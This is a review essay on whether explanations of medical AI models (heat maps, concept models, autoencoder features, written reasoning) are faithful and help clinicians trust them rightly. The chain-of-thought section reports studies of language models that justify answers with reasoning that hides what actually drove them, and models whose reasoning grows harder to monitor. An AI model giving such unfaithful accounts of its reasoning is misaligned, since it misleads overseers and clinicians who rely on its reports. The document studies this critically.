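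A saliency map can highlight a lesion even if the lesion did not drive the model's score. A tumour is often the most conspicuous thing in the image, so a method that only picks out conspicuous things will find it. A map that spreads its heat evenly over the image is useless, but it still gets some credit, because it puts a tenth of its heat on a lesion that fills a tenth of the image. People nevertheless tend to accept a map if it highlights the disease, and *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) reports that in mammography such a map is usually read as evidence that the cancer drove the score.

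In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and made the maps again. This erases what the network learned, so an explanation of that learning should change completely. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but those from guided backpropagation hardly did, and they looked much like the output of a simple program that traces the edges in a photograph. People who found those maps convincing were seeing the image's outlines and learning nothing about the network.

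Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They checked how well the maps located the abnormality, whether randomizing the network's weights changed the maps, and whether the maps stayed similar when the researchers retrained the network or used a different design. All eight failed at least one test. Five failed the random-weights test on images of collapsed lungs, and two failed it on images of pneumonia.

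These results come from older networks, and researchers have since developed more direct tests. *Soft-CAM* (2025) uses the deletion test, in which a program hides the patch of the image that the heatmap marks as most important, then the next most important, and records the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful to the network, confidence should fall quickly.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applied the test to a network that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and clear. It compared seven ways of making heat maps and several ways of hiding a patch. The figures below are average confidence over the whole deletion, so lower is better.

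| Order of deletion | Patches painted black | Patches left out of the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

None of the heat-map methods was clearly better than deleting patches at random when the researchers painted the patches black, but all of them were better when the researchers removed the patches from the network's calculation. The network had never seen a scan with black squares, so its confidence probably dropped sharply because of the squares and not because the tumour was missing. A developer could therefore report the same heat maps as faithful or worthless, depending on the test.

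The two best methods tied at 0.336, although their maps of scans without lesions looked noticeably different from each other. A radiologist shown both would have no way to choose between them. The network was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking may not carry over to more accurate networks, though Poolpol and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation should describe a bad model as accurately as a good one.

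In pathology, a single slide is too large to process at once, so the network cuts it into tiles and gives each an *attention weight*, which determines how much that tile counts towards the diagnosis. A map of these weights comes closer to explaining the diagnosis because the weights are part of the model's own calculation, but it is still incomplete. *SCALE* (2026) observes that attention maps mostly show where the evidence is, not what about the tissue matters. A large weight also doesn't show which diagnosis a tile supported. On a slide the network called malignant, a heavily weighted tile could have been the strongest evidence for "benign". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) cites earlier findings that the maps may reflect only correlations.

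*GCE-MIL* (2026) tested whether the highlighted tiles alone are enough to produce the diagnosis, and whether the diagnosis changes without them. It reports that existing attention methods failed both tests, but it also proposes a replacement for those methods, which is an incentive to judge them strictly.

### The case against explaining opaque models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, whatever method produced it. If it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation that is right for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which patients those are. Rudin also shows two nearly identical heat maps for a picture of a dog, one explaining why a network might call it a Siberian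 husky and the other why it might call it a flute. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read directly.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* that an explanation program fits a second, simpler function to the opaque model's answers and offers that function's reasons, which need not be the reasons for the original answers. The doctor gets what they call "ersatz understanding", which feels like insight but leaves the model as opaque as before. They add that two very similar patients may get quite different explanations.

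In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) concentrate on the doctor looking at one patient's result. Their example is a heat map for a chest X-ray that a network has labelled as pneumonia. The hottest region may contain a cloudy patch of lung, the edge of the heart and a slight difference in texture left by the scanner. The map can't show which of these mattered, and the doctor naturally assumes it was the cloudy patch. Ghassemi and colleagues advise hospitals to rely on thorough testing instead, though they accept that developers can use explanations to look for faults.

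Defenders mostly concede that the explanations are approximate but say they are still useful. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, writing in the *Hastings Center Report*, argue that an explanation can improve a user's "functional understanding" of a system without reproducing its internal process. A doctor could learn from many explanations that a network performs poorly on rotated X-rays, which would help the doctor decide when to rely on it. They also argue that explanations can help doctors working with programs make better decisions and justify them to others.

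In *Why We Do Need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà and colleagues (2025) respond to the suggestion that testing could replace explanation. They accept many of the technical complaints about explanation, but worry that clinical validation alone cannot stop people from losing control of the systems they use. They regard explanation as the main safeguard against this.

Rudin's argument is strongest against an explanation that claims to cover the whole model. It has less force against an exact answer to a narrow question, such as how a network's predicted risk changes when asthma is switched from "no" to "yes". If the risk falls in 940 of 1,000 records, that result describes the network itself, so there is no copy whose fidelity must be estimated. The result is accurate even though it omits almost everything else the network does. Babic and colleagues are right that it gives no insight into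 the mechanism, but a hospital deciding whether to send asthmatics home can still act on it.

Heat maps are not exact in this way, but they can help researchers choose an exact test, as they did for DeGrave and colleagues. If those maps had been misleading, swapping the letters in the corners of the X-rays would have had no effect, and the researchers would have lost only a little time. The risk is much greater when a map looks reassuring. If a heat map is centred on the lung, researchers have no reason to test further, but by Ghassemi and colleagues' argument the network could still have used something other than the disease.

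An approximate explanation can therefore help to find a fault in a model, but it is poor evidence that the model has none. This limits the second premise of Craven's argument. Someone can check whether a short rule list asks about asthma by reading all of it, but reading a tree with 97% fidelity to a network doesn't rule out that the network uses asthma.

### Deciding through named signs

A different response is to build a network so that the explanation is a step in the decision. A *concept bottleneck model* has two parts. The first, g, looks at an image x and scores a list of medical signs, such as "irregular shape" or "skin thickening". The second, f, sees only those scores and makes the diagnosis:

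signs = g(x), diagnosis = f(signs)

If f is simple, a doctor can read it, much as a pathologist could read Xcyt's formula. A doctor who disagrees with one of the scores can correct it and see whether the diagnosis changes. The first part is still an opaque network, so the design depends on each score measuring what it is labeled as measuring.

*Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for checking this. One of its datasets has 254 ultrasound images of breast lesions, each labelled with seven signs that radiologists use. The results below come from training with every label available.

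| Model | AUC for the signs | AUC for the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Basic concept bottleneck | 0.591 | 0.799 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.589 | 0.815 |
| Yang and colleagues' model | 0.641 | 0.806 |
| Ordinary opaque network | – | 0.805 |

The concept models diagnosed about as well as the opaque network, so the design does not seem to have reduced accuracy on this small dataset. The AUC of 0.59 in the first column is worrying because it is not far above guessing, yet the models somehow produced fairly good diagnoses from these poor scores.

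This may not be a problem, because the figure is an average and one or two well-recognised signs could account for most of the diagnosis. But the scores could also contain information that their labels don't describe. This can easily happen in the concept embedding model, which represents each sign by a long list of numbers instead of a single score, because those numbers don't all have to be about the sign. Yang and colleagues' model works in the same way. If the scores do contain other information, "irregular shape" is partly a name for whatever improved the network's diagnoses.

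Accuracy figures can hide the weakness. On a set of skin images, Yang and colleagues' model was right 90% of the time about whether a sign was present, but its AUC was only 0.62. Presumably most of the 22 signs are absent from most images, so a model can be right nearly always by predicting "absent".

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the diagnosis depends on the signs. On ultrasound scans for a dangerous condition of the placenta, they set every sign score above 0.1 to zero, which removed nearly all the positive findings. The AUC for the diagnosis fell from 0.867 to 0.702. They take this as confirmation that the classifier relies strongly on the signs. It clearly does rely on them, but 0.702 is still well above the 0.5 expected from chance. In this design, a sign with a score of zero is still represented by a list of numbers computed from the image, and part of the remaining accuracy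 may come from those numbers.

In one of the paper's examples, correcting the score for "skin thickening" changed a wrong diagnosis of "benign" to "malignant". A heat map doesn't allow this kind of correction. Before relying on the model, a hospital would want to know its accuracy for each sign separately, and how well it diagnoses when the second part gets only a yes or no for each sign.

### Features found inside a network

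Concept models can use only the signs their designers thought of. Other methods are meant to reveal what an already trained network has learned to detect. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to models that summarise abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and blood tests.

The CT model turns each scan into 2,048 numbers, most of which mix several unrelated things. Holland and colleagues trained a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite these numbers using a dictionary of 8,192 features. Only 40 features can be active for any one scan, and the network must be able to rebuild the original numbers from them. Because so few can be active at once, each feature tends to represent one recognisable thing.

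A language model then proposed a name for each feature. It read material from 20 patients in whom the feature was strongly active and 20 in whom it was inactive, and wrote one sentence describing the difference. To check the sentence, the researchers gave it to the language model with material from 40 new patients in random order and asked which patients had the feature. They counted a feature as interpretable if at least 75% of the model's answers were right, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

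The pass rate was 88.6% for features from written reports and 52.5% for those from CT images. The researchers ran the test only on features linked to at least one later disease. A description can also pass while failing for one patient in four, which is a fairly low standard for validation.

A feature that fails can still be meaningful. The language model judged image features by reading the matching radiology reports, so it could not name anything the reports left out. One feature that failed was associated with later sepsis. Radiologists who looked at the scans saw that it responded to severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel.

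No one has yet explained another feature, I87. It was associated with 96 of the 141 later diseases in the study, more than any other feature. It often appears in patients who have had their gallbladder removed, but that doesn't account for its links with disease. Holland and colleagues suggest that it may be a sign of illness that medicine has not yet recognised. It could also be a sign of treatment, like a chest drain. An inspector who found a diagnostic model relying on I87 would not know which of these the model was using.

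Glyph is meant to discover signs of disease, but it could also help with approving models. Some of its features respond to tubes, drains and the traces of past surgery. A developer could check whether a diagnostic model built on the same numbers depends on these features, even without suspecting beforehand that the model relied on drains.

These features are closer to the model in use than a heat map is, because they are derived from the numbers the model computes, but they are still a reconstruction. The chosen autoencoder recovered over 90% of the variation in those numbers, and the remainder could include a rare but dangerous pattern, like the asthmatics in the missing 3%.

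### When the model writes out its reasons

A large language model can explain a diagnosis in fluent medical English, which is closer to what Michalski asked for than a heat map is. It usually writes its reasoning before the answer, a practice known as *chain of thought*. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can contribute to the answer, but it can also be a plausible argument for an answer the model would have given anyway.

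Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the second possibility in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and almost never mentioned the pattern when explaining their choice. In medicine, a model could similarly follow a referral letter that says "probably a heart attack" and then justify the diagnosis entirely from the electrocardiogram.

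Researchers have run such tests on medical questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, who removed the steps of a model's reasoning one at a time and checked whether its answer changed. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps, and removing a step improved it about as often as it harmed it. Another audit, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), reached a similar conclusion, as its title suggests.

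Afolabi and colleagues' 10% probably understates the role of the reasoning. If three findings all point to pneumonia, removing any one of them will leave the answer unchanged, even if the model used all three. *MamaReason* (2026) mentions a test by Lanham and colleagues that avoids this problem by cutting the reasoning short and asking for an answer. If the answer is already fixed after the first line, the rest can't have produced it. Afolabi and colleagues' study was also small and used only multiple-choice questions, which are very different from a patient's notes.

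Researchers can instead change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes to match. But the answer may change only because the model tends to follow any text it is given. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) reports that this tendency dominates in medical models that read images, and that earlier tests did not control for it.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the position stated in its title, while a paper it cites argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning every hint. That is a fair point about faithfulness, since a model that leaves out the referral letter may still have used the electrocardiogram. But the omission is serious for validation, because the omitted influence may be the shortcut an inspector is looking for. Having doctors grade the reasoning doesn't solve this, because they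 can confirm that an argument is medically sound but not that it produced the diagnosis.

As models improve, their written reasoning is also becoming less complete. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A doctor who reads a short, tidy explanation from such a model may be seeing only a small part of its reasoning.

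This has made direct examination of the networks more urgent, but the specialists have lowered their aims. Lindsey's team at Anthropic spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts and explain how the parts work together. Over the past year it has moved towards tools that can help with safety within about 18 months. It wants to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, in case its written reasoning does not reveal a problem. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. For now, a hospital that uses one of these models for diagnosis cannot get a full account of how the model decides, even from the company that built it.

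## Whether people who inspect a model trust it rightly

Craven wrote that users gain confidence in a learning system by finding out how it decides. A hospital benefits only if that confidence is *warranted*, meaning that it matches the system's reliability. Suppose a doctor examines two pneumonia models, a sound one and a faulty one that would send asthmatics home, and then trusts both more. Only the sound model deserves the added trust. The third premise of the argument for inspection is that people who inspect a model will trust it more if it is sound and less if it is faulty. A survey showing that trust went up cannot test this premise, because it doesn't measure whether the model deserved the trust.

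Researchers usually show doctors an explanation of one result at a time, often a heat map, and record what the doctors decide. Few experiments have let people inspect the model itself.

### Two ways to rely on advice wrongly

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is what people do with the advice they get, and it can go wrong in two ways.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
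|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate |

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) traces both errors to a mismatch between how much a clinician trusts a system and how reliable it is for the case at hand. Reliability on the particular case matters because a doctor whose trust matches a program's average accuracy could still follow it on the cases it gets wrong.

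For a yes-or-no question, the two errors add up simply. If a program is right in a share a of cases, and doctors reject a share u of its right answers and follow a share o of its wrong ones, then

doctors' error rate = a·u + (1 − a)·o

Suppose a program that looks for bleeding in the brain reads 80% of scans correctly, and doctors reject 15% of its right answers and follow 40% of its wrong ones. The doctors then misread 12% of all scans through under-reliance and 8% through over-reliance. Their total error rate is 20%, the same as the program's alone, even though they catch most of its mistakes.

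If doctors are then given explanations so convincing that they reject only 5% of the right answers but follow 70% of the wrong ones, their error rate falls to 18%. But they now catch only 30% of the program's mistakes, down from 60%. A rise in average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. An experiment that tests this has to include wrong advice and report the results for it separately.

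### What doctors ask for

Doctors have wanted explanations from medical computer programs for a long time. In 1980 Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians about programs that give advice on diagnosis and treatment (*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, 1981). Shortliffe had built one of the best known of these programs, MYCIN, which advised on infections using rules that experts had written. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for such programs on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to 2 (important).

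| A program should… | Average rating |
|---|---|
| be able to explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

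Explanation came top. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate.

The survey supports Craven's view that users want to know how a system decides, but it doesn't show that they care more about explanations than about accuracy. The statement about diagnosis was that a program should never be wrong, which doctors don't expect of their colleagues either. None of the 15 statements was about whether a program should be as accurate as a specialist. Teach and Shortliffe interpreted the low rating of the diagnosis statement as a willingness to accept a program that performs like a human expert.

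The sample was also unusual. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors, from a group of 149 with a 41% response rate. The conclusion about dogmatic programs is a prediction, since nobody in the survey used a program or turned one down.

*Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026), a more recent study, comes closer to comparing explanations with accuracy directly. In it, 275 Spanish health professionals were given 16 short descriptions of clinical AI systems. The descriptions varied in eight respects, including stated accuracy, whether the system provided explanations, whether the interface was familiar and whether colleagues agreed about the system. Explainability had a large effect on trust (coefficient 0.63), while stated accuracy had a much smaller one (0.10).

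The participants rated imaginary systems, and the effect of accuracy must depend partly on how far apart the stated accuracies were. Accuracy would probably have mattered more in a comparison of 60% with 99% than in one of 88% with 92%. Still, the result supports the first half of Craven's claim, because people seem to trust a system more when it can give explanations.

The biggest influence on trust in the study was a familiar interface, at 0.71, followed by agreement among colleagues, at 0.64. A familiar interface has no bearing on whether a model handles asthma correctly. If an explanation raises trust in the same way, it will do so for faulty models too, and a company could win doctors over more cheaply by improving the explanations than by improving the diagnoses. In 1981, Teach and Shortliffe advised designers to have programs justify their advice in terms that are "understandable and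 persuasive", a recommendation that seems more troubling given this risk.

### Seeing the model and missing the mistake

In experiments on New York apartment prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues showed people the whole model, which few other studies have done. The final version of their paper, published in 2021, covers several experiments with 3,800 participants. People guessed the predictions of a two-feature formula best when they could see its weights. The researchers also wanted to know whether seeing the weights helped people notice when the formula was badly wrong.

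Participants were tested on an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formulas added a large sum for each bathroom, so they priced it far too high. Anyone who could see the weights had enough information to work this out. Participants saw the formula's prediction and then estimated the price themselves, and the researchers measured how far they corrected the prediction.

People who saw the weights corrected the mistake less than people who saw only the prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded them, so they paid less attention to the apartment itself. When the researchers pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage largely disappeared. In general, people didn't follow the formula's predictions more closely when they could read it, so they weren't simply trusting it more because it was readable.

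This result casts some doubt on the third premise, because the formula was short, described the model accurately, and was on the screen when people needed it. But the participants were members of the public without special knowledge of the Manhattan property market, and they were pricing apartments one by one. The doctors who objected to the asthma rule, by contrast, were asked about the rule on its own, with no patient waiting, and knew enough medicine to find it strange.

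Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested clinicians with deliberately faulty models in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model for some patients and from a biased one for others, such as a model that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease.

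| Predictions from | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The loss of accuracy was about two points smaller with the heat maps, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The maps may have done nothing, or they may have undone as much as two-thirds of the damage, but they didn't make the biased model safe to use. If they had worked as intended, the clinicians would have seen that the biased model relied on the wrong part of the image and ignored it, and almost none of the loss would have remained. About two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be biased in this systematic way, so they were unlikely to look for such a fault.

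Some programs add a confidence score to each answer, which doctors may take as a kind of explanation. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) describes an online study in which 28 health professionals used a breast-cancer program with such scores. High scores raised the professionals' trust but also led to over-reliance and lower diagnostic accuracy. Low scores made them slower and less inclined to agree with the program. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study was small.

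### Radiologists and annotated scans

Explanations look better in two studies of radiologists, although both have design weaknesses. In the larger one, 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised readers, such as other doctors and trainees, looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI program's answer, and once with both the answer and annotations on the scan. The program was correct on 80% of the scans. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2026.

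Relying on the model too little did more harm than relying on it too much. Readers who were uncertain often rejected the model's correct answers, and the annotations made them less likely to do so. This helped most on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) found that correct, annotated AI advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, compared with readers who had no AI. If a reader would be right about 80 scans in 100 unaided (odds of 4 to 1), the advice would raise this to about 88. But showing people the right answer usually improves their accuracy even without annotations, so the figure is little help in judging what the annotations added.

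The finding about under-reliance also partly reflects the mix of cases. The program gave 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so over-reliance would have caused as many wrong diagnoses as under-reliance only if readers had accepted wrong answers at four times the rate at which they rejected right ones. With a program this accurate, persuading people to agree more often will usually raise their average accuracy, so a higher average doesn't show that they can spot the program's mistakes.

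Under-reliance is common elsewhere too. *Calibrating Reliance*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, covers more than 300 medical professionals in six kinds of diagnosis, including knee scans, heart tracings and endoscopy. The participants made a decision, saw the program's advice, and decided again, which separates those who followed the advice from those who already agreed with it. The advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points. People relied on it appropriately well under half the time, and they more often erred by ignoring it than by following it.

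The second radiology study, led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan, directly tested the effect of wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three rounds: alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus heat maps. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the recommendations by one category on the scale radiologists use to grade suspicion.

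When radiologists saw the altered advice before making their own reading, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%) without heat maps and 32 of 180 (18%) with them. When they saw it afterwards, it led them to abandon a correct first reading in 34% of cases without heat maps and 17% with them. The least experienced readers benefited most from the heat maps, but even the most experienced still made errors in about one altered case in six.

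This is the best evidence here that an explanation can reduce over-reliance, and the effect is large. One reason for caution is the small number of radiologists. Another is that the round with heat maps came last, so they were reading the same mammograms for the third time and had more experience with the program. The gap of at least a month between rounds limits what they could remember but doesn't remove the effect of practice.

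The errors were also artificial, because the researchers made them by altering the program's recommendation. A heat map made from the network would presumably still reflect its original finding, so a radiologist could notice that the map and the advice didn't match. When a network makes its own mistake, the map comes from the same mistaken calculation, and there may be no such mismatch to notice.

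### Doctors, students and the public

The most detailed comparison of explanations concerns skin disease. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment with 623 members of the public and another with 153 primary care doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026, according to HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026).

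Members of the public saw 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI program misclassified two of them. Everyone saw the program's answer and confidence level. Depending on the group, some also saw a heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy compared with the same people working without AI.

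| What people saw | Program right | Program wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Answer and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Answer and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Answer and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

In the table, the kinds of explanation that helped more when the program was right also did more damage when it was wrong. The loss in each row is 1.5 to 1.7 times the gain. The explanations seem to have made people agree with the program more often without making them better at judging when to agree. If they had produced warranted confidence, the gains in the first column would have risen while the losses in the second moved towards zero.

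Written explanations still gave the best overall result, because the program was right five times out of six. Compared with the bare answer, they added 4.8 points when it was right and subtracted a further 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects held for a less accurate program, the explanations would do more harm than good when it was right less than about 58% of the time. Accuracy could easily be that low in a group of patients for whom a generally good model works badly.

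Three dermatologists had rated the quality of the explanations. When the diagnosis was right, the public's preference for written explanations over heat maps and similar images was clearest among explanations rated poor. A separate network had made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V then produced reasons for it, so its text could be fluent and medically sensible without describing how the network reached the diagnosis. When the network misclassified a harmless mole as a melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's shape, border and colour in terms that fitted a melanoma.

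The doctors had a harder task because they had to type in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, with no list of options. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge protected them.

Some of this protection may come from how the experiment measured it. Bad advice cannot much lower the score of a doctor who already gets nearly nine photographs in ten wrong without help. The doctors also avoided over-reliance partly by rejecting a great deal of good advice, which counts as under-reliance in the table of right and wrong reliance. The program was right about four times in five, so anyone who had copied its answer into the first box every time would have scored close to 80%.

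Xu and colleagues did make a fairer comparison by giving the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the program more than the doctors did. But their measure of deference has a similar problem. They classed as deferential anyone who never got a case right when the program was wrong. Someone who knows little dermatology will often fit that description without following the program, so it is not surprising that "deferential" participants also scored worse before they saw any advice.

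The results on doctors' confidence are more encouraging for Craven's claim. Without AI, the doctors' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.08. With written explanations the correlation was 0.49, and it persisted even when the program was wrong, while the other kinds of advice then made confidence match accuracy less well. This is close to warranted confidence, but the 153 doctors were divided among four kinds of explanation, so each group had only about 38. Among the public, written explanations had the opposite effect when the program was wrong. Lead author Orson Xu says in MIT's announcement, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

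The written explanations did not improve doctors' accuracy more than the answer alone did. Doctors who saw only the answer improved most, by about 26 points, compared with 18 for those with written explanations. This difference could easily be due to chance, though news reports emphasized it.

The share of deferential doctors was 19 percentage points higher when doctors saw the program's answer and a written explanation before making up their own minds. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the program's. Pesapane's team gives similar advice for mammograms.

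### More confidence with little more accuracy

In several studies, explanations raised doctors' confidence more clearly than their accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system that explains its diagnoses in the terms dermatologists use and marks the areas of skin its reasons refer to. Compared with a conventional AI system, it significantly increased clinicians' trust in the program and confidence in their own diagnoses. Their accuracy rose too, but not by enough to rule out chance.

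A follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a gain. Average accuracy, counting melanomas and harmless moles equally, rose from 79.9% with the AI's answer alone to 82.7% with explanations. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Some of those changes will be due to chance, but a hospital could not assume that any particular doctor would benefit.

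*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports a similar pattern among kidney specialists and obstetricians. With the tool, these clinicians became significantly more confident in their diagnoses but not significantly more accurate. The paper treats this as a success, saying that clinicians checked their intuitions against the tool's evidence, which let them "decouple their confidence from the model's raw accuracy".

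Greater confidence without greater accuracy may be a good thing. A doctor who makes the right diagnosis but orders three unnecessary tests out of doubt would be better off with more confidence, and a doctor who doesn't accept the model's output unquestioningly is behaving sensibly. But a rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy may also be a sign of misplaced trust. To tell which it is, researchers would have to report the change in confidence separately for cases the doctors got right and cases they got wrong. The extra confidence is warranted only if most of it is in correct diagnoses.

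### Telling people where the model fails

There may be better ways to give people warranted confidence in a model than explaining how it works. Gurney and colleagues had 272 people make decisions with an AI system's help and compared five ways of informing them about its performance. Stating the system's overall accuracy, which is the usual practice, did not improve their decisions. Information about how it had done on similar past cases did, and helped most when the system was wrong but confident.

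The likely reason is that overall accuracy doesn't distinguish one patient from another. If a program is right 90% of the time, a doctor who knows nothing else does best to follow it nearly always. If the doctor also learns that it was right about only 11 of the last 20 patients with this kind of lesion, that is a reason to set its answer aside for this patient while still trusting it for others.

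People made these better decisions without reporting that they understood the system any better. This contradicts Craven's account, in which users become confident by learning how the system decides. In this experiment, participants relied on the system more appropriately after learning how often it had been right, which is a kind of test result. Gurney and colleagues conclude that people learn how far to trust a system more from experience than from explanation. The experiment gives only limited support for applying that conclusion to hospitals, since the participants may not have been clinicians.

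The method also depends on somebody deciding which past cases count as similar. For the pneumonia model, a display of similar patients would have shown that earlier patients with asthma survived, as the model predicted, and so would have given doctors more confidence in the dangerous rule.

### Leaving inspection to a few experts

Most of these failures happened while someone was deciding a single case with the program's answer in view. A hospital could instead ask a small group to inspect a model before anyone uses it. The inspectors would have days rather than minutes, could combine medical and statistical knowledge, and would have no recommendation about a particular patient to sway them. They could also test their suspicions, as the pneumonia team did when it asked its doctors about the asthma rule.

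An experiment in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's paper on LIME gives this idea some support. The researchers deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow, so the model learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and ten of the students said they trusted it. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

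Here students with some training looked at a model as a whole, found its fault and lowered their trust. But reliance on snow is an easy fault to recognise, and the students never saw a sound model. The explanations may have made them better judges, as the third premise requires, or just more suspicious of every model.

Data scientists did less well with more realistic material. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 of them examine models with two popular tools, then surveyed 197 more. One tool displayed SHAP scores, and the other displayed generalized additive models, the type whose graphs revealed the problem with asthma. Many trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the graphs showed, so a readable model and technical training are evidently not enough for someone to inspect a model well.

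How much confidence should a hospital have in a model that its inspectors have approved? Let q be the share of candidate models that have a serious fault, m the chance that inspectors approve a faulty model, and s the chance that they approve a sound one. By Bayes' rule,

P(faulty | approved) = q·m / [q·m + (1 − q)·s]

Suppose one model in five is faulty and inspectors approve 90% of sound ones. If they also approve 70% of faulty ones, their approval lowers the chance of a fault from 20% only to about 16%. If they approve 20% of faulty ones, it lowers the chance to about 5%. A hospital can't tell how much an approval lowers the risk unless it knows how often its own inspectors approve sound and faulty models. It could estimate these rates by mixing models with planted faults among the real ones, much as airports test baggage screeners with dummy weapons.

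This matters more because many other people will trust a model on the inspectors' word. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions, yet reported getting little support from them when a system was uncertain or wrong. In the Spanish study, agreement among colleagues affected trust about as much as explainability did. So an expert group that wrongly approves a model could mislead a whole hospital, which is more dangerous than a single doctor misreading one patient's heat map.

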